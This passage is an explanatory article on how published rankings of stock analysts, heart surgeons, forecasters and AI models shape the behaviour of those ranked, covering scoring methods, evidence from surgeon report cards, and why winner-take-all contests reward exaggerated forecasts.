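# How published accuracy rankings change the behavior of those being ranked

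## What gets ranked and how the scores are computed

A published accuracy ranking orders people, firms or systems by how accurate or successful their past work was. Magazines and data companies publish rankings of stock analysts, several American states publish them for heart surgeons, and websites publish them for forecasters and AI models. Readers use these rankings to decide whom to trust or hire. The people and firms ranked can gain or lose money, customers and reputation, so they have a reason to raise their scores, whether by doing better work or by other means.

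New York State publishes the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. A surgeon can lower their rate by operating more skilfully, or by declining patients who seem more likely to die than the state's statistical model predicts. Similarly, a company that builds AI models can train a better model, or it can privately test several versions of one model on a public leaderboard and release the one that scored highest, partly by luck. Both shortcuts work without a false statement because of how the scores are calculated, and the calculation differs a good deal between rankings.

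### Stock analysts

Banks and brokers employ "sell-side" analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and advise clients which shares to buy or sell. The best-known ranking of these analysts is a poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which has asked fund managers and their staff each year since 1972 which analysts helped them most. The magazine publishes the top three in each industry along with the runners-up, and the trade calls the winners All-Stars.

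The poll is now called Extel. According to DeLuca (2025), in *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research*, the 2025 edition drew on more than 4,400 investment professionals at 1,705 asset management firms. Extel weights their votes by the commissions each firm pays for trading, and previously weighted them by the assets each firm managed, so a large fund manager has more influence than a small one. Jung, Lu and Wu (2019), in *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?*, examined the votes from 2001 to 2014, when scores typically ran from 0 to 40, and found that third and fourth place differed by only 1.57 points on average.

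Voters consider more than accuracy. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* lists earnings estimates, industry knowledge, written reports, stock picks and responsiveness to investors' requests as criteria. Jung and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that voters tend to value industry knowledge, accessibility and access to company managers somewhat more than forecasts and stock picks. An analyst can therefore gain votes by returning calls faster. Banks also canvass for votes. Morgan Stanley (2026) sent clients a list of its analysts and asked them to consider awarding five-star votes.

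The same votes can produce different winners, depending on how they are counted. In Extel's 2025 table of firms, J.P. Morgan came first and Evercore ISI came fourth. But Evercore ISI (2025) announced that it was first "on a weighted basis", which gives extra credit for the highest places.

StarMine, a rating system formerly owned by the data company Refinitiv and now by LSEG, scores analysts without using votes. Refinitiv's *StarMine Analyst Awards* (2019) lists two main prizes, one for the accuracy of analysts' earnings estimates compared with their peers' and one for the returns on their recommendations. StarMine computes the scores for both from estimates and recommendations in I/B/E/S, a commercial database. To score recommendations, it simulates a portfolio that follows the analyst's advice and compares its return with that of the whole industry, as the South China Morning Post's *StarMine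 awards rank analysts against their peers* explained for the 2007 awards.

Researchers use the same database to build accuracy scores of their own. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, ordered all the analysts covering a stock by the size of their errors and turned each rank into a score:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

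The most accurate analyst on a stock gets 100, the least accurate gets 0, and the second most accurate of five gets 75. An analyst's score for the year is the average across all the stocks they cover. The scores depend only on rank, so an analyst whose forecast is off by a cent may place just one rank above an analyst whose forecast is off by a dollar.

Groysberg and colleagues used that score to find out what banks pay for. They obtained the pay records of a leading investment bank and analyzed 401 yearly pay packages from 1994 to 2005. All-Stars, counting runners-up, earned 61% more than unranked colleagues after adjustment for factors such as experience and the size of the companies they covered. That figure compares different people, and All-Stars may be better analysts in ways the data do not capture. When the same analyst gained or lost the title, pay rose or fell by 16%, which is a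 better estimate of what the title itself adds to pay in a given year. That estimate may be too low for analysts who win year after year, because they seldom lose the title and so contribute little to the comparison.

Forecast accuracy had no detectable effect on pay. The bank's research director did not track it, and considered an analyst good if clients paid for the work, "whether or not they get the earnings, or for that matter, stock prices, right". But very inaccurate analysts were more likely to leave for a lesser bank or drop out of the business. Once the researchers controlled for the investors' votes behind the All-Star title, the pay premium for the title disappeared. The bank was apparently paying for client support, which the poll measures.

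The *Wall Street Journal* calculated its list of top stock-pickers from recommendations alone. A place on the list was associated with 23% higher pay, or 11% when comparing the same analyst's pay on and off the list. Much of this premium seemed to come from the public recognition rather than the stock-picking itself. With rewards this large for finishing near the top, an analyst who is behind may gain by issuing a forecast further from everyone else's than the analyst's own information justifies.

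### Heart surgeons

Since around 1990, New York has published death rates after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. (Medical Economics gives 1989 as the year New York became the first state to publish death rates for heart surgeons' patients.) Raw death rates would make surgeons who accept the sickest patients look worse, so the state adjusts the rates to account for this.

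New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) sets out the method. Hospitals send the department about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and kidney failure. From thousands of past operations the department estimates how strongly each relevant fact predicts death, which gives every new patient a predicted probability of dying. Adding up these probabilities over a surgeon's patients gives the expected deaths, the number to expect if the surgeon performed exactly as well as the state as a whole. The published figure is then:

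risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

Suppose a surgeon performs 200 operations, the model predicts 4.4 deaths, and the statewide death rate is 2.2%. If four patients die, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 4 ÷ 4.4 × 2.2%, or 2.0%, which is better than the statewide rate. One more death would raise it to 2.5%, which is worse.

Actual death rates are lower than in this example, which makes the problem of small numbers worse. In 2015, New York's 38 bypass hospitals had 130 deaths in 8,356 operations, a rate of 1.56%. Risk adjustment changed some hospitals' rates considerably. Buffalo General Hospital and NewYork-Presbyterian's Columbia hospital had almost the same raw death rate, 2.11% and 2.07%. But Buffalo's patients had lower recorded risk, with an expected death rate of 1.25% against Columbia's 2.06%, so Buffalo's risk-adjusted rate was 2.62%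 and Columbia's was 1.56%.

Yet chance could explain even a gap that large. The department publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rate, and Buffalo's ran from 1.26% to 4.82%, which includes the state average. Of the 38 hospitals, only University Hospital in Brooklyn, where 6 of 36 patients died, differed from the state average by more than chance would readily explain. The department pools three years of operations for each surgeon, but the uncertainty remains large. A surgeon of exactly average skill with 4.4 expected deaths will often have two more or two fewer by chance. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* adds that death rates have become less useful for telling good surgeons from poor ones as heart surgery has become safer.

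The adjustment also depends on which risk factors hospitals record. A hospital that records more of them raises its expected deaths and so lowers its published rate, even if its surgical results stay the same. To guard against error, the department checks its data against other databases, reviews samples of medical records and makes hospitals correct serious coding problems. The adjustment does not account for risks that the form leaves out, so a surgeon who sees such a risk has a reason to refuse the patient.

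Ranking high seems to have brought surgeons few extra patients. Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. Yet good results did not lead to a larger market share, although the reports did have some influence on which surgeons elderly patients chose in the early 1990s. Ranking low had a greater effect, as surgeons with the highest patient death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after a report came out.

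Patients' ratings cannot replace these figures. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* compared the results that five states published for 614 heart surgeons with the surgeons' scores on consumer websites, and found essentially no correlation (−0.06). Surgeons, like analysts, can rank high with their clients and low on measured results, or the reverse.

### Forecasters

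Forecasting sites ask for probabilities, such as the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

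The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Designing such a rule takes some care, as a comparison with a simpler rule shows. The simpler rule uses the gap between the forecast and the outcome without squaring it. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, we can calculate the expected score for several possible reports, first under the Brier rule and then under the simpler one.

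| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score under the Brier rule by reporting 70%, but under the plain gap by claiming certainty. If the forecaster believes p and reports r, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is uncertainty that the forecaster cannot remove, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when r equals p. This guarantee applies only to the expected score, so a forecaster whose sole aim is to finish first may still do better by exaggerating.

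A raw Brier score also depends on how difficult the questions are, and the main sites correct for this in different ways. Good Judgment Open is a public site that grew out of a research project on forecasting tournaments. It uses an older form of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores on a yes-or-no question range from 0 to 2. Each day, it compares a forecaster's score with the median score on that question. It then multiplies the average difference by the share of days the forecaster had an active forecast.

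Metaculus, another public site, scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal (0.98 and 0.998), but the second forecaster's logarithmic penalty is 50% larger. Metaculus ranks forecasters against each other by a peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithm and the average of everyone else's. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened, when all the others gave 60%, earns about 29 points. The site averages these points over the time a question stays open. It keeps a separate leaderboard for a baseline score, which compares forecasts with a guess made without any knowledge of the question and which a forecaster can build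 up by answering many questions.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI models and groups of human forecasters together. Its questions concern events that have not yet happened, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. ForecastBench adds new questions continually and different models answer different sets, so it estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the Brier scores accordingly.

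Money is a smaller part of the reward on forecasting sites than on Wall Street. Metaculus pays prizes in some tournaments, and Good Judgment, the company that runs Good Judgment Open, recruits some of its paid "Superforecasters" from the top of that site's rankings.

### AI models

Most published scores for AI models come from benchmarks with fixed questions and known answers. A model that answers 150 of 200 questions correctly scores 75%, no matter which other models take the test. Anyone with access to the questions can repeat the measurement, including the developer, who can test every draft of a model before release.

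The Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) works by votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. No answer key exists, so the Arena can cover open-ended work such as drafting a letter, but what it measures is the preference of the people who turn up to vote. The resulting Arena score has no meaning for a model on its own. It comes from a statistical model of paired contests, known as Bradley–Terry, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

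probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning a vote. If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64% of the votes between them, and if it leads by 400 points, 91%. The calculation finds the ratings under which the actual votes would have been most likely. If A beats B in 640 of 1,000 votes, A's rating should be 100 points above B's. If a third model, C, then ties with B, it gets B's rating, and the formula predicts that C would lose to A 64% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. One number per model cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or where A is better at code and B at poetry.

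Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a model to be ranked. Some pairs of models are compared more often than others, so the calculation reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the ratings. Luck still affects the ratings under these rules. After 1,000 votes between two equally good models, the margin of error on the difference between their ratings is roughly 20 points in either direction. The Arena also lets developers test several variants under anonymous labels before a public release, which gives them several chances at a lucky rating.

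A high ranking is mainly useful as advertising. Developers quote their rankings when they launch a model, and customers without the time to test a dozen models can use the leaderboard to draw up a shortlist.

### Three effects of publication

Suppose a state starts publishing surgeons' results, and five years later fewer bypass patients die. Patients may have moved to the surgeons with better records. Surgeons may have put more effort into their work, by retraining or improving care after the operation. Or they may have acted strategically, by turning away risky patients or recording more risk factors for the patients they accept. The first two changes save lives, but strategic behavior can improve every published figure while some patients go without an operation that would have helped them.

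People who disagree about report cards disagree largely about the relative size of these effects. Dranove et al. (2003) describe supporters who expect publication to guide patients to the best doctors and give every doctor a reason to improve, and skeptics who expect doctors to game the system. It can be hard to classify a hospital's response as effort or gaming. The New York State Department of Health credits its program with leading hospitals to change procedures that had produced poor results, which is effort. It also counts as progress that hospitals have "refined patient criteria". That may mean sending difficult cases to the surgeons best able to handle them, or turning those patients away. Death rates among patients who had surgery cannot be used to tell which happened, because they exclude the patients whom surgeons turned away.

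## Whether published rankings improve performance

Hannan and colleagues found that New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell 41% as the state introduced report cards, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. The rate might have fallen without report cards if surgery was getting safer everywhere. It might also have fallen without any improvement in care if hospitals had begun sending their sickest patients to other states.

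### New York and the rest of the country

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues at Duke University (1998) examined both possibilities in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, using national records from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over. New York began its profiling program in 1989. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationally, before adjusting for how ill the patients were. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state.

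Much of New York's improvement therefore matched a national trend. If the state had only kept pace with the country, its death rate in 1992 would have been 81% of its 1987 rate. It was actually 67%, about a sixth lower than the national trend would have produced. By this comparison, the report cards could account for at most that sixth.

Peterson and colleagues found that the share of elderly patients who left New York for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and that elderly people who had a heart attack in New York became more likely to get a bypass. Critics of the program had claimed that New York surgeons were protecting their records by transferring risky patients out of state, and *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* mentions a review that counted substantial numbers going to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The overall decline among elderly patients could still hide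 a rise in transfers among the very sickest.

Even the extra sixth may have had other causes. New York started its program after finding large differences between its surgeons' results, and a state with more poor performers has more room to improve, whether or not it publishes anything. New York also didn't publish death rates for individual surgeons until December 1991 (Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues, 2004, *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities*). The Duke data include only about a year of operations after that, and any improvement before then must have come from something else.

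The state's health department was also working directly with hospitals. Mark Chassin, a physician and professor quoted in *'Managed competition'* (1997), thought publication had led to improvement through peer pressure and the department's targeted efforts. He doubted that competition for patients had contributed much. The department could have made those efforts without publishing a ranking.

Finally, surgeons may have operated on healthier patients. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* says Dranove et al. found this in New York and Pennsylvania. Peterson and colleagues report that the recorded risk of New York's patients was rising, which counts against this explanation unless hospitals were simply recording more risk. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* noted their caution that the results might not hold for younger patients or for the years after 1992.

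### Named surgeons in Britain

England later provided a better test. In June 2013, its health service began publishing death rates for named surgeons in several specialties. The bowel cancer rates cover planned operations but not emergency ones, so researchers could compare the two. In *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection*, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) followed 111,431 patients diagnosed with bowel cancer between April 2011 and March 2015.

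| Patients | Deaths counted | Before June 2013 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned operation (published) | Within 90 days of surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Emergency or urgent operation (not published) | Within 90 days of surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| No major operation (not published) | Within six months of diagnosis | 32.6% | 32.1% |

Deaths after planned surgery were already declining, but the decline became steeper once publication began, a statistically significant change (p = 0.03). At the earlier death rate, about 180 more of the later patients would have died, although the existing trend accounts for some of that difference. Surgeons do not seem to have lowered the death rate by turning patients away, since 63% of all bowel cancer patients had a major operation both before and after publication began.

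This is much better evidence than New York's, because a general improvement in hospitals should have helped emergency patients too. It is still not conclusive. According to LSHTM (the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine), the researchers said that an observational study could not settle cause and effect. For example, if hospitals had become better at preparing frail patients in the weeks before an operation, planned surgery would have become safer, but emergency patients would not have benefited because they don't have weeks to prepare. Death rates for whole hospitals had also been public since 2010, so the study measures the additional effect of naming surgeons when hospitals were already ranked.

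British heart surgeons have had their names attached to their results since 2004, according to *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* (Ganeshan and Baburi, 2021). The Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery (SCTS), which publishes the results, has claimed that public reporting produced a 50% improvement in risk-adjusted death rates, according to Digital Health's *Heart surgeons call for more public data*. But the society also tells patients in its *Outcome Data* that the same patient having the same operation would have done considerably better in 2020 than in the 1990s. Such progress would lower death rates even without publication, and the 50% figure does not separate the two effects.

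Reviewers of many such studies lean towards a modest benefit. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that systematic reviews found mostly positive effects on patients' results, but that the findings of the underlying studies varied widely. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (August 2026) calls the evidence mixed and the gains "modest but meaningful". It does not pool the studies into one estimate, and its main figure is still the 41% fall in New York between 1989 and 1992.

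### Whether patients move to better surgeons

Patients could benefit greatly if published rankings sent them to surgeons who were already good. In the New York data that Jha and Epstein studied for *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, the best tenth of surgeons had a risk-adjusted death rate of 1.58% and the worst tenth 3.20%, according to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*. Yet hospitals with good results did not gain market share, even though the information was free and easy to get, as Jha remarked in the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*.

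Mukamel and colleagues did find a response in individual patients' choices of surgeon. They took 13,078 Medicare patients who had bypass surgery in 1991 or 1992, just before or just after the first surgeon-level report, and modeled which surgeon each patient went to among all those working in the area. The model also included distance and the referring doctor's usual hospital.

Patients and their doctors already knew something about surgeons before the report came out, so the researchers split each surgeon's death rate into two parts. They estimated the first from facts that anyone could have observed, such as the surgeon's hospital and years of experience. The second was the remainder, which was news to readers of the report. If publication mattered, this second part should have affected choices in 1992 but not in 1991.

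Before publication, an extra percentage point of unexpected deaths had no detectable effect on the odds that a patient would choose a surgeon. Afterwards, it cut those odds by 6%. The observable part of the death rate mattered about equally in both years, while patients gave less weight to a surgeon's experience, apparently because they now had better information. The hidden part of the death rate began to matter only when the state revealed it, which is good evidence that publication itself changed where patients went.

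The reports did not change patients' choice of surgeon very much. A surgeon whose death rate turned out two percentage points worse than expected would lose about 12 patients in every 100. This small effect also helps explain why Jha and Epstein saw no movement between hospitals. A hospital employs several surgeons, and if some turn out better than expected and others worse, their gains and losses partly cancel. Patients may also have learned most from the first report, since later ones would often have repeated what people already knew. Many doctors ignored the reports. In a survey of New York cardiologists that Mukamel and colleagues cite, only 38% said the information affected their referrals.

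Some patients also benefited more than others. Those from neighborhoods with average or high levels of education responded to the new information, with little difference between black and white patients, but those from the least educated neighborhoods did not. After publication, these patients tended to end up with surgeons whose observable characteristics predicted higher death rates. Mukamel and colleagues suggest that the better surgeons' schedules had filled up. If so, some of the gain to one group was a loss to the other, at least until good surgeons could take on more operations.

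### Whether the worst surgeons leave

Average results can also improve because the worst performers stop working. Jha and Epstein found that after New York published a report card, 20% of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in the state, compared with 5% of the rest. Surgeons with poor results might have stopped anyway because they lost referrals or their hospital's confidence, and the study had no state without report cards for comparison. The 31 surgeons who stopped had a median age of 61, so some were near retirement. Jha and Epstein tried to contact them all, and of the 18 who answered the survey questions, 10 said the report card had not influenced their decision. People may be reluctant to admit that a bad grade ended their career, so these answers are also weak evidence.

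Not every departure made patients safer. Nine of the 25 surgeons the researchers could trace were still doing bypass operations outside New York, where their patients no longer counted in New York's figures.

Departures could explain only a small part of the fall in deaths. A fifth of the bottom quarter is 5% of all surgeons. If these surgeons did an average number of operations and lost patients at twice the average rate, moving their patients to average surgeons would cut the state's death rate by about 5%. Hannan and colleagues reported a fall of 41%, and found improvement among the best and middle thirds of providers as well as the worst. Most of that fall must have come from surgeons and hospitals that stayed.

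### Professional pride

Surgeons who stayed might have worked harder to avoid losing patients, but few patients moved, so surgeons had little income at stake. They might also have worked harder because they disliked finding out that they were worse than their colleagues. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) used the introduction of report cards in Pennsylvania to separate these two motives.

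The report cards gave surgeons new information about their own performance that was unrelated to patient demand. A surgeon who cared only about profit would ignore this information and respond only to changes in the number of patients they could expect. Kolstad found that surgeons did respond to the new information, and that this response was four times as large as their response to profit.

This supports the view that report cards changed how surgeons worked. The estimate is based on differences in what surgeons learned from the report cards, so it does not assume that the report cards caused a whole state's trend. However, the four-to-one ratio may be partly due to the weak financial incentive, and it might not hold for a ranking that brings its winners a lot of business. "Pride" here covers every motive other than patient demand, which could include embarrassment in front of colleagues.

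If surgeons mainly want to know how they compare, a confidential letter might work as well as published scores. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) argues against this, citing work by Dranove et al. and by Chen and Meinecke in which quality improved when report cards were public. But hospitals can also make large gains by other means. *Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG* (2024) describes a program of surgical coaching and training in nonsurgical skills after which bypass deaths fell by 61.7%. This is another before-and-after comparison, so coaching may not explain the whole decline, but the same doubt applies to New York's smaller decline.

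England now also gives surgeons private feedback. The health service's National Consultant Information Programme covers over 500 procedures in 13 surgical specialties, according to GIRFT's *National Consultant Information Programme (NCIP)*. General surgeons can review their own results up to March 2025, according to ACPGBI's *New general surgery dashboard and data refresh for National Consultant Information Programme*. Only senior doctors and medical managers have access, so patients cannot see the results.

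### Stock analysts

It is harder to tell whether rankings make stock analysts more accurate. The All-Star poll has run for decades, so researchers have no recent period without it for comparison.

Stickel (1992) compared earnings forecasts for the same company at the same date and found that All-Stars' were more accurate than other analysts'. All-Stars also issued forecasts more often, and share prices rose more after their large upward revisions than after other analysts'. But this shows only that good forecasters tend to rank well, since voters may have picked people who were already accurate. One analyst in a later survey said that being ranked greatly improved access to company managers, so the title may also make forecasting easier.

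Aharoni, Shemesh and Zapatero (2019), in *Does Competition between Stars Increase Output?*, came closer to testing for a causal effect. They reasoned that an All-Star should try harder on a stock that another All-Star also covers, because the two compete directly there. They counted only the top three analysts in each industry as stars, and compared 18,157 forecasts that stars made for large companies between 2002 and 2015.

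Star analysts' forecasts were more accurate on stocks that another star also covered. The average error was smaller by about 5% of the company's earnings, or 10 cents a share for a company that earned $2.00 a share, a reduction of over 20% in a star's typical error. The comparison allowed for permanent differences between companies and between analysts, so the result does not simply reflect stars choosing to cover predictable companies. It also held among only those stocks that had switched between having one star and having several.

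Still, two stars covering the same stock may simply be good analysts who learn from each other's work. To rule this out, Aharoni and colleagues looked at what happened when one of them lost the title, after the magazine announced its winners in October. A demoted analyst often keeps covering the same stock, so the remaining star can still learn from that analyst's work but faces weaker competition for rank. The remaining star's errors rose substantially in the year after the announcement, even when the demoted analyst kept covering the stock.

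Errors did not rise on stocks that still had at least two stars after the demotion. They should also have risen on those stocks if a slump in the industry had caused one analyst to lose the title and made every company in it harder to forecast.

The ranking seems to cause more accurate forecasts on some stocks, but analysts may not become more accurate overall, because they may be spending less time on other companies. A star covers about 12 stocks, and roughly 60% of these are also covered by another star. The study compares these shared stocks with the rest. If stars spent less time on the stocks no other star covers, the gap between the two groups would widen even if their total effort stayed the same.

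The poll gives star analysts some reason to try to out-forecast other stars on the stocks they share. Aharoni and colleagues counted how many shared stocks each star had forecast more accurately than the other stars, and found that analysts with more of these wins tended to move up in the next year's ranking. Once they accounted for these wins, an analyst's average accuracy across all stocks no longer helped predict who would move up.

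## How prizes for first place reward exaggerated forecasts

Competition for rank seems to have made star analysts more accurate on the stocks they covered in common. It can also give forecasters a reason to publish something other than their best estimate. Reporting honest probabilities gives a forecaster the best expected Brier score, but when only first place wins a prize, a forecaster with a good score can still come second and win nothing. A forecaster who wants the prize should therefore report whatever gives the best chance of finishing first, which is often not the honest forecast.

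### Ten forecasters who agree

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the best Brier score on this one question wins a prize. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 71% instead, that forecaster's expected Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.2101, but their chance of winning rises from 10% to 70%, because they will have the best score if the event happens.

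The other nine can do the same, so someone reports 72%, someone else 73%, and the reports climb towards 100%. But if all ten reported 100%, each would again win a tenth of the time, and anyone who dropped to 99% would win alone the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. The contest can instead settle with seven forecasters at 100% and three at 0%. The seven then share a 70% chance of winning and the three share a 30% chance, so each wins a tenth of the time and nobody can gain by changing their report.

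The average of the ten reports is still 70%, although nobody reported it. The contestants agree completely, but their reports make them appear to disagree as much as possible, and someone who relies on the winner's forecast gets either 100% or 0%. With two or three contestants, all would stay at 100%, because half or a third of the prize is worth more than a 30% chance of winning it alone.

### Two forecasters who disagree

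In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled two forecasters who report on the same event and care partly about their own score and partly about beating each other. They found that a forecaster who wants to win should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe. They analyzed both a forecaster who faces an honest rival and a pair who both want to win.

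*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who care only about winning. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster expects 20% of the time. If the first reports 91% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which they expect 80% of the time. This requires a good guess at what the rival will report, but no new information about the event.

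This exaggeration looks like overconfidence. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. If the same forecaster reports 85% to win, the published record will show events happening less often than forecast. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a reader who adjusts correctly for the exaggeration can still get well-calibrated probabilities. That adjustment would require knowing how much each forecaster wanted to win.

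Exaggeration does not always make the average forecast less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite later work by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all rely on the same public information, so a simple average of their forecasts gives it too much weight. Competing forecasters rely more on what only they know. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

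### Many questions and many contestants

If contestants agreed on every question, a tiny shift on one question would break the tie, even in a contest with a hundred questions. But when contestants know different things, their total scores will usually differ by more than a tiny shift can make up. To change the ranking, a contestant has to exaggerate by a larger amount or on more questions. This makes the expected total worse but more variable, which can improve the chance of winning for a contestant who needs an unusually good score.

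Almost everyone needs an unusually good score to win a large contest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 questions on events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total score of exactly 25, where lower is better. A less skilled rival says 40% or 60% at random. The rival's total averages 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating 25, because the rival's guesses may happen to lean toward the actual outcome on well over half the questions. Against twenty such rivals, the perfect forecaster would win only about one contest in twenty.

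Aldous then simulated a contest with 300 people and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. Everyone answered every question, so nobody could gain by picking easy ones. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 about three-quarters of the time. Yet the contest's winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate contestants never won. Near-perfect forecasters give almost the same answers and get almost the same score, while among a hundred slightly worse forecasters, a few will be lucky enough to beat that score.

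The paradox depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, so that even the best had a typical error of 5 to 15 points, more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win than less accurate ones, though by less than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves less room for lucky deviations. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, found that their top performers stayed accurate in later years, so high scores there reflected skill to a considerable degree.

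Aldous's contestants all report their estimates honestly, and the best of them lose only when they have bad luck. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Competing in a Prediction Tournament*, den Rooijen (2026) used the same simulation to test whether contestants could do better by exaggerating. The rule that worked best for a perfect forecaster turned a belief of 70% into a report of about 82%, and 30% into 18%. The table shows wins in 100,000 simulated contests, where an equal share would be 333.

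| What the 299 rivals do | Wins for an honest perfect forecaster | Wins for a perfect forecaster who exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 0 | 1,874 |
| Half exaggerate | 0 | 0 |
| All exaggerate | 2,891 | 0 |

The perfect forecaster does best by acting differently from everyone else. When half of the rivals exaggerated, the perfect forecaster never won by being honest or by exaggerating as they did, but won 379 times by exaggerating on a random half of the questions and by a larger amount. The least accurate contestants gained nothing from exaggerating, probably because their forecasts already varied widely. These results depend on the same assumptions as Aldous's model, including perfect forecasters, so the win counts should not be applied directly to a real contest.

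### Economists and basketball fans

Economists at banks, manufacturers and consultancies have long sent their forecasts to surveys that name a winner. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* holds an annual dinner to honor the previous year's most accurate forecaster. When Laurence Meyer was nominated to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast. Reporters have little reason to draw attention to the worst forecasters, so a bold forecast that fails attracts little bad publicity.

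Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modeled this market with economists who all have the same information. Their pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity from making the winning forecast, which is split among everyone who made it. They would all publish the same number if only accuracy mattered. If only publicity mattered, their forecasts would spread out in proportion to how likely each outcome was, as they did when seven of the ten forecasters chose 100% and three chose 0%. Economists whose employers value publicity most should forecast furthest from the consensus.

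Laster and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,197 forecasts of annual U.S. economic growth made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. Industrial corporations use forecasts mainly for their own planning, and their forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to attract clients, differed from it by 0.82 points. Banks, econometric modelers and securities firms fell in between. The pattern was about the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between years.

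Moving away from the consensus did not make forecasts more accurate. Only one of the 38 firms with long records had smaller errors than the consensus over the whole period. Four firms beat it between 1977 and 1986, but none of them did again between 1987 and 1995. The independent forecasters had the largest errors.

This is what the model predicts, but other explanations are possible. Independent forecasters may have had poorer information or unusual methods, or may have been overconfident. The type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Laster and colleagues also suggest that journalists may call on economists with extreme views whether or not those views turn out to be right. An economist could then gain publicity from an extreme forecast without ever winning.

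A contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, is a more direct example. Each year, contestants submit up to two statistical models that give a probability for every possible game in the American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes. Landgraf was deliberately doing what the theory recommends, but one winner's account doesn't show how many contestants do this or how much it helps them.

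### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, honesty cannot be strictly the best policy for every contestant in every situation. They therefore designed a contest that uses chance, which they call the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For a single question, it works as follows:

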